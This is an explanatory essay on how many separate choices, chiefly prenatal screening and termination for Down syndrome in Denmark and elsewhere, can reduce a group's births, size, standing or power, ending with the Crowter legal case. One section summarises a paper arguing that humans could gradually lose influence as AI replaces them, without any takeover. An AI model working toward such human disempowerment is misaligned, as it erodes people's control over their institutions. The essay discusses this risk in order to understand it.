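# How separate individual choices can eliminate a group, and whether humans could lose standing to AI in the same way

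## How separate choices can shrink a group

A group of people can shrink or disappear through many separate decisions that nobody made with the group in mind. The most debated example is prenatal screening for Down syndrome, which estimates the chance that a fetus has the condition. Denmark has offered this screening to all pregnant women since 2004, and births of children with Down syndrome halved within about three years, as Mayor reported in *Denmark halves Down's births by non-invasive screening in early pregnancy* (2007). In 2019, 18 children with Down syndrome were born there. Some AI researchers now argue that humans in general could lose their influence through a similar build-up of ordinary decisions.

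The journalist Sarah Zhang wrote in *The Last Children of Down Syndrome* (2020), an article for The Atlantic, that few people say in public that they want to "eliminate" the condition. Better health care has more than doubled the life expectancy of people with Down syndrome, and most children who have it now learn to read and write. Yet about 95% of Danish women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. In an interview, *Sarah Zhang Probes the Dwindling Number of Children Born with Down Syndrome* (Erdmann, 2021), Zhang said she found it strange that people so seldom see this usual choice in public.

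### Down syndrome, the tests and the decision

People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, one of the structures that carry a cell's genes. In about 95% of them, every cell has three copies instead of two, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Down Syndrome*. All have some intellectual disability, usually mild to moderate, and about half are born with a heart defect. Most cases are not inherited. The extra chromosome usually comes from a random error when an egg or sperm cell forms, according to MedlinePlus' *Down syndrome*, so almost any couple can have a child with the condition, though the chance rises with the mother's age.

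A leaflet for pregnant women from England's National Health Service, *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome*, describes the steps of testing. A first screening test sorts pregnancies into lower and higher chance. A woman with a higher-chance result can stop there, have non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), or go straight to a diagnostic test. NIPT is a second screening test, which examines fragments of placental DNA in her blood. It isn't certain either, although at least nine in ten of its higher-chance results for Down syndrome are correct. A diagnostic test is needed for a certain answer. A doctor uses a fine needle to take cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus, and one woman in 200 miscarries as a result. If the test confirms the condition, the woman decides whether to continue the pregnancy.

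The leaflet says of that choice, "It is your decision." It also tells her that around 5% of babies with Down syndrome die before their first birthday, that most people with the condition live into their 60s or longer, and that most lead healthy and fulfilled lives. No test can show how the condition will affect her own child.

The 95% figure is the termination rate among pregnancies with a confirmed prenatal diagnosis, but it is easy to misread as the rate among all affected pregnancies. Suppose 100 women carry a fetus with Down syndrome, 60 of them get a diagnosis, and 57 of those 60 end the pregnancy. The termination rate after diagnosis is 95%, but 43 of the 100 pregnancies continue, leaving miscarriages aside. The drop in births depends as much on how many women take the tests as on how many end the pregnancy after a diagnosis.

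### Uncoordinated does not mean independent

Each woman in these figures decides about one pregnancy for her own reasons, without coordinating with the others or aiming for any overall number. Their decisions may still have common causes, since all of them are offered the same tests and live among the same beliefs about disability.

In The MIT Press Reader's *The Case for Having a Baby With Down Syndrome*, the bioethicist Chris Kaposy says he thinks one such cause is bias. Western cultures prize independence, he argues, and the stigma against people who depend on others pushes many separate decisions the same way. A 2015 Danish survey fits this argument. According to The Copenhagen Post's *More Danes choosing to keep Down's Syndrome babies* (2018), 70% of respondents would end a pregnancy with Down syndrome because they did not think the child would have a worthy life. The national Down syndrome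 association replied that better information was changing this view.

But Kaposy infers bias by setting aside other motives for parents who have good access to health care. The letters that readers sent Zhang suggest Kaposy may have set aside too much. Several came from people who, while deciding, had worried about what would happen to their child after their own deaths. That worry can come from love and a realistic view of public services. Many parents' decisions still share this cause, because it depends on what a country provides for adults with disabilities. In that sense, as Zhang told Erdmann, the structure of society constrains individual decisions.

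### Results that differ from what the choosers want

An aggregate effect is a result that many choices produce together but no single choice brings about. Such an effect can differ from what every chooser wants. In the best-known demonstration, *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) used coins on a board to explore how much two groups could separate if everyone wanted only to avoid being heavily outnumbered.

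A table of twelve people is enough to see how it works. Six belong to group A and six to group B. Each person looks at the two neighbours on the left and the two on the right, and is content if at least two of the four belong to his or her own group. They start in strict alternation, with the row closing into a ring:

A B A B A B A B A B A B

Everyone has exactly two neighbours of the same group, and everyone is content. Then the sixth and seventh people swap chairs, for some reason that has nothing to do with groups:

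A B A B A A B B A B A B

Four people now have only one neighbour of their own kind. Going from left to right, anyone who is still discontented when the turn comes squeezes in at the nearest place that meets the rule, moving right if two places are equally near. Each move changes the surroundings of other people, and some who were content become discontented and take a turn later. After five moves everyone is content again:

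A A A A B B B B B B A A

On the ring, this means each group forms one solid block. On average, three of each person's four neighbours now come from their own group, although nobody had asked for more than two.

Schelling ran the exercise with 70 people in a random line, each wanting at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group. At first, 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone was satisfied, but 81.5% of neighbours were now from the same group, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour from the other group. A line that alternated between the two groups would also have satisfied everyone. Schelling concluded that one can seldom infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together.

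Zhang wrote about Denmark that when decisions swing so heavily one way, they seem to reflect a whole society's judgment about the lives of people with Down syndrome. Schelling's warning doesn't apply to part of her inference, because the termination rate after diagnosis counts individual decisions, and those do agree. But his model casts doubt on inferences like her next one, from what women decide about a pregnancy to what they think of living people with Down syndrome or want for the group.

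Schelling acknowledged that his model left out organised exclusion and the sorting of rich from poor, and that both might matter more than his own subject. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. The model therefore shows that unplanned choices can produce a drastic result, but it takes historical evidence to establish whether they did so in a particular country.

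Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, described a different mechanism in 1966 and named it "the tyranny of small decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weather but were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Each assumed the train would still run in a snowstorm. Revenue fell, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

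Kahn argued that ticket sales did not measure what the line was worth to residents. Suppose 10,000 residents each spend $10 a year on tickets but would pay $15 to be sure of having a train, and the line costs $120,000 a year to run. Sales bring in $100,000, so the railway closes a service that its users value at $150,000. Each traveller chose between a train and a bus on a given day, but nobody asked them whether to keep the railway. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers decide. Odum (1982) later applied the idea in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* to problems such as the loss of prime farmland and the decline of the Florida Everglades.

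Kahn's test was whether the same people would have voted for the combined result of their choices. A Danish poll came close to asking this about Down syndrome. *Down Syndrome heading for extinction in Denmark* (Christian W, 2015) reported an Epinion survey for the broadcaster DR in which 60% of Danes, including over 70% of the men and about half of the women, called it good that considerably fewer children with Down syndrome were being born. Most Danes may therefore not be in the position of the Ithaca commuters, who all regretted losing their railway. However, "considerably fewer" is not "none", and the poll reports the view of the general public, of whom the people with most at stake are a tiny part. Separate choices can also add up to a result that a majority welcomes and a minority suffers.

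### Four kinds of loss

The headline of that 2015 article referred to extinction, and its text said the condition could be gone in 30 years, but the decline was in births. People in this debate tend to treat four losses as one, though a group can suffer one without the others.

A fall in births does not necessarily make a group smaller, because its size also depends on how long its members live. When births and lifespans are steady, the number of living members is roughly the yearly births multiplied by the average lifespan. If births drop from 100 a year to 50 while the average lifespan rises from 30 years to 60, the group eventually returns to 3,000 people, but they are older on average. Down Syndrome Education International (2020) reported estimates of about 8,031 births a year of children with Down syndrome across Europe between 2011 and 2015, and a living population of 417,000.

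A group has disappeared when no members remain. Even if births of children with Down syndrome stopped tomorrow, people born this year could still be alive in the 2080s. Because the condition arises by chance, such births would resume as soon as women stopped testing or stopped acting on the results.

A group's standing is how much its interests count in the decisions of other people and of institutions. Lower standing is a loss for people already alive. *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries*, from the United Nations' regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that many people with Down syndrome and their families see the systematic search for affected fetuses as undermining their dignity. Whether standing falls when births fall has to be settled by evidence. Zhang describes longer lives and better schooling, which shows that at least some conditions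 of life can improve while births decline.

A group has power if it can affect decisions itself, through votes, money, work it could withhold, or organisations that officials have to deal with. A group can have very little power even when other people care a great deal about it, as they do about infants. A group can also lose power without getting smaller.

That last possibility is the one that matters for AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces people in them, without a takeover or any coordinated attempt to gain power. Institutions serve people largely because they need people's work and participation, which the paper calls implicit alignment. Each decision to replace a person with AI slightly reduces that need. Any such loss is still mostly in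 the future, so past cases in which separate choices shrank a group are among the few sources of evidence about how it might happen.

### Six questions for the cases

Down syndrome is one such case. Other cases are embryo selection, the shortage of girls in South Korea and the effect of cochlear implants on signing Deaf communities. They differ in ways that matter for the comparison with AI, and we can see these differences by asking six questions.

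1. Who chooses, and who loses? At Schelling's table and on Kahn's railway the same people do both, so the choosers at least feel the result. Parents deciding after a prenatal diagnosis seldom have Down syndrome themselves.

2. Who set the options? A pregnant woman does not decide which tests her health service offers or pays for. Ástríður Stefánsdóttir, an ethicist at the University of Iceland, told UNRIC that parents' choices are private and deserve support, but that which screening to offer is a professional and political question on which disabled people should have a central voice. *Countrywide Variables Associated With the Reduction of Fetuses With Down Syndrome* (2026) models how far government provision and funding of screening go with fewer births. The more such policies explain, the less accurate it is to say that nobody planned anything.

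3. Is the group renewed from outside? New members with Down syndrome arrive by chance, in families with no history of the condition. A community held together by a language needs people to pass the language on, and it may not recover from a gap of a generation.

4. Is the loss self-correcting or self-reinforcing? It is self-correcting if it makes further loss less likely, for instance because scarcity makes the missing members more valued. It is self-reinforcing if it makes further loss more likely. Schelling's table is of this second kind, since each move gives somebody else a reason to move. Fewer births of children with Down syndrome could work the same way if specialist services closed and parents then found the prospect harder.

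5. Do living members keep their power? A group whose births are falling may still have citizens with votes, relatives who lobby and associations with money. If those go too, the group loses its means of resisting the next loss.

6. Who could reverse it? Parents could choose differently, a ministry could change what it funds, or a court could strike down a law. Sometimes the only people able to reverse a loss are those who gain from it, and sometimes, as with the rails to Ithaca, the thing has gone by the time anyone wants it back.

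## Down syndrome births after screening in four countries

In September 2004 the Danish National Board of Health told doctors to inform every pregnant woman about screening for Down syndrome and to offer it to those who wanted it. Until then, doctors had mainly offered a diagnostic test to women aged 35 or over, and fewer than half of them took it. *Impact of a new national screening policy for Down's syndrome in Denmark* (Ekelund, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2008) tracks the change using a national registry of chromosome test results from before and after birth.

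The new screening test combined the mother's age, an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck and the levels of two proteins in the mother's blood. A computer program used these to calculate the odds that the fetus had Down syndrome, for example 1 in 1,250. A woman whose odds were higher than a cut-off, usually around 1 in 300, could then have a diagnostic test. All 15 Danish counties adopted the scheme, the last of them starting in 2006. About 63% of pregnant women had the screening in 2005 and 84% in 2006.

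Among the women who took part, the test detected 86% of affected pregnancies in 2005 and 93% in 2006. It also gave many false alarms, as only about one in 20 of the 1,899 women with a higher-chance result in 2006 was carrying a fetus with Down syndrome. It was still a much better guide than age. Of the women who had a diagnostic test because of their age that year, only one in 75 had an affected pregnancy. Doctors found more cases even as the yearly number of diagnostic tests fell from 7,524 in 2000 to 3,510 in 2006.

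Between 55 and 65 children with Down syndrome were born in Denmark each year from 2000 to 2004, then 31 in 2005 and 32 in 2006. This halving made the news. Ekelund and colleagues used the ages of Danish mothers to estimate that, without any prenatal testing, there would have been 121 such births in 2000 and 135 in 2006. So actual births were already down to about half the expected number before the guideline, and fell to about a quarter after it.

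Births then stopped falling steeply. Lou, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *National screening guidelines and developments in prenatal diagnoses and live births*, traced the registry from 1973 to 2016 and found that births settled at 23 to 35 a year. The first count for a year can be too low, because doctors diagnose some children only in the following year. DKNyt's *Kun 20 nyfødte med Downs syndrom i 2011*, a Danish news report, listed 33, 28, 29, 27, 25 and 20 births for 2006 to 2011, an apparent steady decline. The figure for 2010 had already risen by four because of late diagnoses. The 20 for 2011 was a first count and probably rose too, since it lies below the range that Lou and colleagues later reported.

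The 18 Down syndrome births in 2019 were the fewest since the registry began in 1970, according to CPH Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born*. Catholic News Agency (2020) quoted an explanation that the low number was probably a random fluctuation. This is plausible, since a yearly count that averages 30 typically varies by five or six by chance. A count of 18 is unusual but doesn't establish a new trend. Seven of the 18 children were diagnosed before birth.

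### A public decision behind the private ones

Lou and colleagues concluded that the marked shifts came from national guidelines and doctors' adherence to them, although prenatal tests improved throughout the period they examined. The 2004 guideline introduced a better test and a universal offer at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate using one country's history. Ekelund and colleagues provide evidence that partly separates them. In 2000, around 20% of pregnant women in Denmark were already having the neck scan because some hospitals had started early, but Down syndrome births stayed at 55 to 65 a year until the state told every county to offer it.

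Canadian data suggest the same. *People living with Down syndrome in Canada* (de Graaf, LaChance and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far births of children with Down syndrome fell below the number expected without terminations. The shortfall stayed just above 40% from 2007 to 2015, although NIPT reached the country in 2013. In 2014, some provinces began paying for the test for women with a higher chance of an affected pregnancy. From 2016 the shortfall was 53%. De Graaf and colleagues say only that the increase may be related to public funding, and they have no comparison group that could confirm it.

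*Det fosterdiagnostiske program i Danmark*, a history by the Danish Council of Ethics, shows that the stated aim of Denmark's prenatal diagnosis programme changed completely as the programme grew. In 1977 a government committee recommended more prenatal diagnosis to prevent the birth of children with lifelong disabilities. The committee calculated that testing some 3,500 women aged 35 or over would prevent 21 births of children with Down syndrome a year. The tests would cost about 9.5 million kroner, and the 21 children would have cost the public just over 13 million. For women aged 30 to 34, the tests would cost 27.3 million and save 12.1 million. Denmark set the age limit at 35 on the basis of these figures.

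In 1994 the health authority dropped that aim after consulting a range of organisations and concluding that prevention no longer matched attitudes in medical practice or the rest of society. The new purpose was to give a woman or couple a sound basis for their own decision, with information as neutral as possible. In 2003 a working group went further and proposed that the family doctor first find out whether a pregnant woman wanted to hear about prenatal testing at all, and say nothing more if she did not. Danish guidelines now state that preventing births is not the goal, as Gadsbøll, Sundberg and colleagues (2025) report in *1. trimester-screeningen og FØTOdatabasen*.

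So the steepest fall in births came ten years after the authorities had given up prevention as their aim, though they could foresee it. The same working group expected the new test to find twice as many fetuses with Down syndrome as the age limit had, and doctors already knew what most women did after a diagnosis. Officials designed and paid for the screening offer, and the women then made their decisions individually. The outcome therefore resulted from policy as well as private choices, though it was not a plan to remove a group.

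### How many births remain

Three rates determine how far such an offer reduces births:

births remaining = births expected without termination × (1 − uptake × detection × termination rate)

Uptake is the share of pregnant women who have the screening. Detection is the share of affected pregnancies among them that the tests find, and the termination rate is the share of diagnosed pregnancies that are terminated. Danish uptake and detection have both been above 90% for years, according to Gadsbøll and colleagues. If both are 90% and the termination rate is 95%, multiplying the three gives the share of expected Down syndrome births that are prevented, about 77%, which leaves about 23%.

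In an illustrative group of 100 pregnancies, all would lead to the birth of a child with Down syndrome if no woman ended her pregnancy. Ten of the women have no screening, and the tests miss the condition in nine of the other 90. Of the 81 women who receive a diagnosis, 77 end the pregnancy and four continue. This leaves 23 births, 19 of them to women who had no diagnosis during pregnancy. This fits the registry findings of Lou and colleagues, in which most of the children born in recent years were diagnosed after birth.

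In this example, the number of births depends most on how many women have the screening. If all 81 women ended the pregnancy, 19 births would remain instead of 23. If only half of pregnant women had the screening, 57 births would remain, even if women's decisions after a diagnosis stayed the same.

For Denmark in 2006, the formula predicts 34 births from an uptake of 84%, a detection rate of 93% and a termination rate of 95%, and there were 32. For 2005 it predicts 64, more than twice the actual 31, mainly because it counts only diagnoses that follow a screening result. The older route was still open that year, and another 2,274 women had a diagnostic test for other reasons, such as their age or a family history. The formula also assumes that every woman with a correct higher-chance result has a diagnostic test, but between 10% and 20% of Danish women with such a result did not.

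Counting each termination as one birth fewer overstates the effect of screening by about a third, because about a quarter of affected pregnancies that reach the fourteenth week end in miscarriage or stillbirth. In Denmark in 2005, doctors diagnosed Down syndrome in 130 fetuses and 31 newborns, 161 in all. Only around 98 of the 130 fetuses would have been born alive. Adding the 31 newborns gives 129, close to the 132 that Ekelund and colleagues had calculated from the mothers' ages. The same correction lowers the detection rate for that year from 86% to 82%, because the cases that screening missed were found only at birth, after the losses.

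### "Nearly 100%" of what?

People usually cite Iceland for the claim that "nearly 100%" of women end a pregnancy with Down syndrome. According to UNRIC, this is the termination rate after a confirmed diagnosis, but only 80–85% of pregnant women have the screening, and two or three children with Down syndrome are born each year. If the Icelandic tests find 90% of affected pregnancies among the women who take them, the formula leaves about a quarter of the expected births even when every woman with a diagnosis ends the pregnancy. The Icelandic ethicist Ástríður Stefánsdóttir warns that it would take around ten years of data to see a real shift in so small a country, where a change from three births one year to two the next is a fall of a third.

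Danish newspapers have made the same mistake. CPH Post wrote that over 98% of fetuses with Down syndrome were aborted in 2014. If that were true of all affected fetuses, the 23 or more children born with Down syndrome that year would have been less than 2% of the total, and Denmark would have had over a thousand affected pregnancies instead of around 150.

In England in 2021, women ended 973 pregnancies after a confirmed diagnosis of Down syndrome, 87.3% of all pregnancies with that diagnosis, according to statistics that Rutter, Hastings and colleagues (2025) cite in *Down Syndrome in British Maternity Care*. Another 700 children with Down syndrome were born that year, so 58% of the 1,673 pregnancies ended in termination. A reader who hears "87%" will probably take it as the share of all these pregnancies, including those without a confirmed diagnosis.

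### Why births held steady in Norway and Scotland

Denmark's sudden drop is unusual. *Impact of National Screening Programs on Down syndrome prevalence and outcomes* (2026) covers all 3.2 million pregnancies in Norway from 1967 to 2021, with data on terminations from 1999. Women ended 20% of pregnancies with Down syndrome in 1999 and 55% in 2021, yet live births with Down syndrome stayed at about 10.6 per 10,000 pregnancies.

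Throughout the period, about 80% of women who received a prenatal diagnosis ended the pregnancy. The share of cases that doctors found before birth rose from about a fifth to 70%. At those rates, 56% of affected pregnancies would be terminated, close to the 55% that the registry recorded. Affected pregnancies also rose by half, from 16.5 to 25.1 per 10,000. Some of that increase probably comes from more complete counting, since early diagnosis identifies pregnancies that would once have miscarried without anyone knowing the cause. But much of the increase is real, because Norwegian women were having children later.

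In *Total and live birth prevalence of singleton pregnancies with Down's syndrome*, Sebire, Wood and colleagues (2026) found that women in Scotland aged 40 or over were 13.5 times as likely as women under 25 to have a recorded pregnancy with Down syndrome, and about seven times as likely to give birth to a child who has it. The second ratio is smaller because older women more often end an affected pregnancy.

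Later motherhood can hide the effect of screening on birth statistics. Suppose younger women have 10 affected pregnancies per 10,000 and older women have 50. If a tenth of mothers are in the older group, the average is 14 per 10,000. If the older group grows to a quarter of all mothers, the average rises to 20. If women then end 30% of affected pregnancies, the rate of affected births is back to 14. *Older mothers and increased impact of prenatal screening* describes this balance in the Netherlands, where the live birth prevalence was stable from 2000 to 2013.

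Scotland had no trend in live births either. Sebire and colleagues counted 1,135 children with Down syndrome born there from 2000 to 2021, not including twins, a live birth prevalence of 9.5. Women ended 42% of the recorded pregnancies. The count is too low. A comparison with laboratory records for April 2019 to December 2020 found that the registry contained only 84 of 127 affected pregnancies. Most Scottish health boards have had recording problems since 2017, so the true number of births may have risen slightly in the last years of the study. NIPT entered the Scottish programme only in September 2020, too late for these figures to show much about its effect.

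In the Scottish study, after adjustment for the mother's age, affected pregnancies were equally common in rich and poor areas, but births of children with Down syndrome were 27% less common in the richest fifth of areas than in the poorest. The obvious explanation is that better-off women more often have the tests or act on the results, although the study did not look at the women's decisions directly.

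### Rising rates in the United States

In the United States, the recorded rate has risen. *Down Syndrome Births Among Live Births from the CDC Wonder Database* (Santoro, Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates from regional registries that look for children with birth defects: 12.78 per 10,000 live births for 1999–2001, 13.56 for 2004–2006, 14.14 for 2010–2014 and 15.55 for 2016–2020. These estimates are adjusted for changes in mothers' ethnic make-up but not for their rising age. The registries applied stricter rules about which states to include for the last period, so part of the last increase may come from the change in method.

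Santoro and colleagues then turned to birth certificates, which cover the whole country. For 2016 to 2025 they found about 5.3 children per 10,000 with a confirmed or pending diagnosis, and no clear trend. That is only a third of the registry rate. Hospitals usually complete the certificate within three days, often before a chromosome test is back, and the entry on Down syndrome was unknown or missing for another 67,000 births. The certificate data begin in 2016, just as the registry series reaches its last period, so they cannot be used to confirm or rule out the rise before that year.

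More children with Down syndrome are born in the United States than before, although terminations after prenatal testing still reduce the number. Massachusetts General Hospital, whose researchers work with de Graaf, reported a reduction of 33%. The average reduction in Europe was 54%, ranging from none in Malta to 83% in Spain. The hospital listed several likely reasons for such differences, including the cost of screening to the couple, religion, how doctors counsel parents and the opportunities open to people with Down syndrome.

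### A condition that returns in every generation

Animal breeders make an inherited trait rarer with each generation by keeping the animals that carry it from reproducing. This kind of selection would have almost no effect on Down syndrome, which is seldom inherited. A small minority of children with Down syndrome inherit a rearranged chromosome from a healthy parent, and only in those families could selection make the condition rarer over the generations. Apart from the mother's age, *A French nationwide study compared various conditions and healthcare use* lists only one established risk factor, an earlier affected pregnancy.

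If every woman with an affected pregnancy had ended it for the past hundred years, the share of new pregnancies with Down syndrome would be practically the same today. The word "extinction" therefore suggests the wrong mechanism. Each year's pregnancies have to be screened anew, and there are more cases to detect as women have children later. In Denmark, the expected number of Down syndrome births grew from 121 to 135 in six years.

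### Fewer births and a larger population

In Europe, Down syndrome births were 54% below the expected level, but the living population of people with Down syndrome in 2015 was only 27% smaller than it would have been without terminations, according to Massachusetts General Hospital. In the United States, births were 33% lower and the population was 21% smaller.

The gap arises because most people living with Down syndrome were born before screening became common. In a hypothetical country where 100 children with Down syndrome are born each year and all live to 60, 6,000 people have the condition. Births then drop by 54%, to 46 a year, and stay there.

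| Years after the drop | Living people born before it | Living people born after it | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 460 | 5,460 | 9% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1,380 | 4,380 | 27% |
| 60 | 0 | 2,760 | 2,760 | 54% |

The number of people with Down syndrome takes a lifetime to fully reflect a change in births. The delay is the same in real countries, although their births did not change in a single year and not everyone born earlier with the condition lived to 60.

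In real countries the number of people living with Down syndrome has also grown, because life expectancy has risen. De Graaf and colleagues put the median lifespan of Canadians with the condition at around four years in 1950, 53 years in 1970 and 59 years from 2000. They estimate that 5,138 people with Down syndrome lived in Canada in 1950 and 22,367 in 2020. Without terminations, the 2020 figure would have been 30,922. Terminations therefore made the population 28% smaller than it would have been, but it still more than quadrupled. The share of people under 20 fell from 84% in 1950 to 38% in 2020, when 30% were 40 or older.

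At present birth rates, Canada's population with Down syndrome would level off near its current size, while without terminations it would roughly double. Canada has about 431 births of children with Down syndrome a year. Multiplied by a lifespan of 59 years, that gives a population of about 25,000, slightly more than today. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since deaths in infancy pull the average lifespan below the median. The difference would be proportionally larger in Denmark, where 30 births a year and a lifespan of 60 years would eventually give a population of about 1,800, compared with about 8,100 at 135 births a year.

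These figures are estimates from models, because few countries keep a full register of people with Down syndrome. For the United States, the Adult Down Syndrome Center's *People Living with Down Syndrome* (2024) gives a population of 220,186 in 2018 and a live birth prevalence of 13.2 per 10,000. That prevalence is well below the 15.55 from the registries for about the same years.

### Information laws and abortion bans

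Lawmakers who wanted to influence these numbers, or the decisions behind them, have tried two approaches. One is to change the information parents receive. In 2008 the US Congress passed the Prenatally and Postnatally Diagnosed Conditions Awareness Act, sponsored by Sam Brownback, a Republican senator who opposed abortion, and Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator who supported abortion rights. The act authorised the government to fund up-to-date information on subjects such as life expectancy and development for parents who receive a diagnosis, and to help them reach support groups. Congress set aside no dedicated money for it. Many states have since passed their own information laws.

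Evidence from Britain suggests that these laws address a real problem. Rutter and colleagues surveyed 280 mothers of children with Down syndrome born between 2019 and 2022. Many described the information they had received as one-sided, outdated or insufficient. Of the 52 women who had a prenatal diagnosis and answered the question, ten had felt pressure from health staff to end the pregnancy, and none had felt pressure to continue it. One mother asked to meet families of children with the condition, but staff could not put her in touch with any. However, the researchers recruited through charities for parents, so the survey leaves out women who ended their pregnancies. It therefore cannot show whether better information would have changed any of their decisions.

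Danish figures weakly suggest that better information may lead more women to continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. The Copenhagen Post reported that two women did so in 2014, two in 2015 and 13 in 2017. A doctor there said his colleagues had been working more closely with the national Down syndrome association for four years, but he would not say that this caused the increase. In 2019 the number was seven. Even 13 births are few compared with the more than 100 fetuses that Danish doctors diagnosed each year in the mid-2000s. Most women who receive a diagnosis have already chosen to be screened, so information that arrives with the result may come late in the process.

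The other approach is to forbid abortions sought because of Down syndrome. North Dakota banned abortions because of a genetic abnormality in 2013, and Indiana, Ohio and several other states followed with bans that named Down syndrome. Ohio's 2017 law made it a crime for a doctor to perform an abortion knowing that the woman wanted it because of a Down syndrome diagnosis. The woman faced no penalty. Supporters saw such laws as protection against discrimination. Opponents said that the decision belongs to the woman and that the threat of prosecution would stop her from talking openly with her doctor. Federal courts blocked some of the bans and let others stand. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and several of these states then banned most abortions for any reason.

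A ban on abortion for one particular reason is hard to enforce, since a woman can keep her reason to herself or travel to another state. The national figures show no effect. In the birth certificates that Santoro and colleagues analysed, the rate of confirmed and pending diagnoses was 5.1 per 10,000 in 2022 and 5.2 in both 2023 and 2024. This is a crude test, because the certificates don't record the diagnosis for most children with Down syndrome, and a national average would dilute a change in a few states. A broad ban may well have a large effect, since Malta, where the law allows hardly any abortions, had no reduction in Down syndrome births. But Malta's law restricts all pregnant women, whatever the condition of the fetus.

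## The Crowter case and the message that selection sends

Heidi Crowter, a British woman with Down syndrome, asked the courts to declare that part of the Abortion Act 1967 violates the human rights of disabled people who are already alive. Most abortions in Britain are lawful only in the first 24 weeks of pregnancy, but section 1(1)(d) sets no time limit if two doctors believe in good faith that there is a substantial risk the child would be "seriously handicapped". Parliament created this difference in 1990, when it lowered the general limit from 28 weeks to 24 and removed the limit for fetal abnormality.

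When the High Court ruled in 2021, Crowter was 25 and newly married, with a job and her own flat. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Crowter v SS for Health and Social Care* (2022), uses her married name, Mrs Carter, as she preferred. Her fellow claimants were Máire Lea-Wilson and her young son Aidan, who also has Down syndrome. Lea-Wilson had decided against screening, and doctors first told her at 35 weeks that Aidan very probably had the condition. The High Court's judgment, *R (Crowter and Ors) v SSHSC* (Singh and Lieven, 2021), quotes her account of what followed. She felt under pressure and blamed by staff for not having had the tests, and she took from it the message that "a life with DS was of no value".

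Few women have a late abortion because of Down syndrome. In 2019, the forms for 19 of the 275 abortions after 24 weeks listed Down syndrome, and six of those forms also listed other conditions. The claimants' concern was what the law implies about people like Crowter and Aidan. "It makes me feel that I shouldn't be here," Crowter told Sky News, as quoted by Live Action News, a pro-life outlet. She added that she knew this wasn't true.

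### What the courts decided

The claimants argued, among other things, that late abortion for disability breached the fetus's right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights. Singh and Lieven rejected both arguments. The European Court of Human Rights has never held that a fetus, even one that could survive outside the womb, has rights under the convention. It leaves each country to decide when the right to life begins, and British courts normally follow its case law.

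The other claims concerned living people. Article 8 of the convention protects private life. The Strasbourg court had accepted, in an Article 8 case about government-funded books with anti-Roma passages, that negative stereotypes can damage a group's sense of identity and self-worth. The claimants said that section 1(1)(d) did the same to disabled people. Professor Scior, a researcher on stigma, gave evidence that the section "powerfully communicates a message" that lives with conditions such as Down syndrome are not worth living. Singh and Lieven were not persuaded because they saw no causal connection between a provision about pregnant women's medical treatment and the discrimination that people with Down syndrome still face.

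The judges also held that even if the law interfered with the claimants' rights, Parliament could justify it. Abortion outside the act's grounds was a crime, so deleting the section would have exposed more women to prosecution, and those women were not represented in the case. At least 16 other European states set a different time limit for serious fetal abnormality. The claimants pointed out that the committee overseeing the United Nations disability convention wanted Britain to change its law, but Britain has not made that convention part of its domestic law.

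Crowter and Aidan could appeal only on the rights of living disabled people. Three judges unanimously dismissed the appeal in November 2022. The Court of Appeal's official summary, *Crowter and Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2022), recognises that the law upsets many disabled people, who may take it to imply that their lives are worth less. That perception was not enough on its own. *Abortion law does not stigmatise living disabled persons*, a post by the barristers' group Landmark Chambers, quotes the test Lord Justice Underhill applied in the main judgment. Something in the law's wording or effect has to convey the message "unequivocally", judged by an objective standard. Lord Justice Peter Jackson instead thought an indirect effect on the claimants could count, but found this one not serious enough.

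*Human rights and foetal impairment grounds for abortion* (Tongue, 2023) highlights another distinction in Underhill's judgment. Underhill accepted that the section may reflect old prejudices against disabled people, but said that causing or substantially contributing to those prejudices was a very different matter.

The Supreme Court then refused to hear the case, and in 2023 Crowter's lawyers announced that they would take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She told Christian Today that society values disabled people equally "after birth but not in the womb" (*Disability campaigner continues fight against discriminatory abortion laws*). By late 2026 there was no news of a judgment. In a separate case, the court found that Poland had violated a woman's right to private life by leaving her unsure whether she could still have a legal abortion, according to *European Court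 of Human Rights Issues New Ruling Against Poland* (2025), a press release from the Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for access to abortion. That ruling concerned legal uncertainty, so it does not decide Crowter's claim.

### The argument behind the case

Disability-rights writers developed the moral version of Crowter's argument in the 1990s, and philosophers call it the expressivist objection. Campbell and Stramondo (2023), in *Expressed Ableism*, set it out like this:

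1. Selecting against a disability sends a negative or disrespectful message about disabled people.
2. There is a moral reason not to send such a message.
3. So there is a moral reason not to select against a disability.

A person can accept all three lines and still think that a particular woman was right to end her pregnancy, because other reasons may outweigh this one. The argument is also not about what the law should forbid. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, one of its main defenders, wanted to change routine testing and the conditions in which people raise disabled children. As Tongue notes, Asch did not want to restrict abortion.

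Defenders of the objection disagree about what the message is. *Expecting Equality* (Jayaram, 2022) distinguishes two versions. In one, a person with a genetic condition concludes from the screening programme that it would have been better if he had never been born. In the other, which is Asch's, selection reduces a person to one trait. After a positive test, the parents know a single fact about their future child, and if they end the pregnancy because of it, they treat that fact as more important than everything else the child might be. Asch argued that disabled people face the same treatment in daily life when others take a specific disability as a sign of general incompetence.

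### Three ways to send a message

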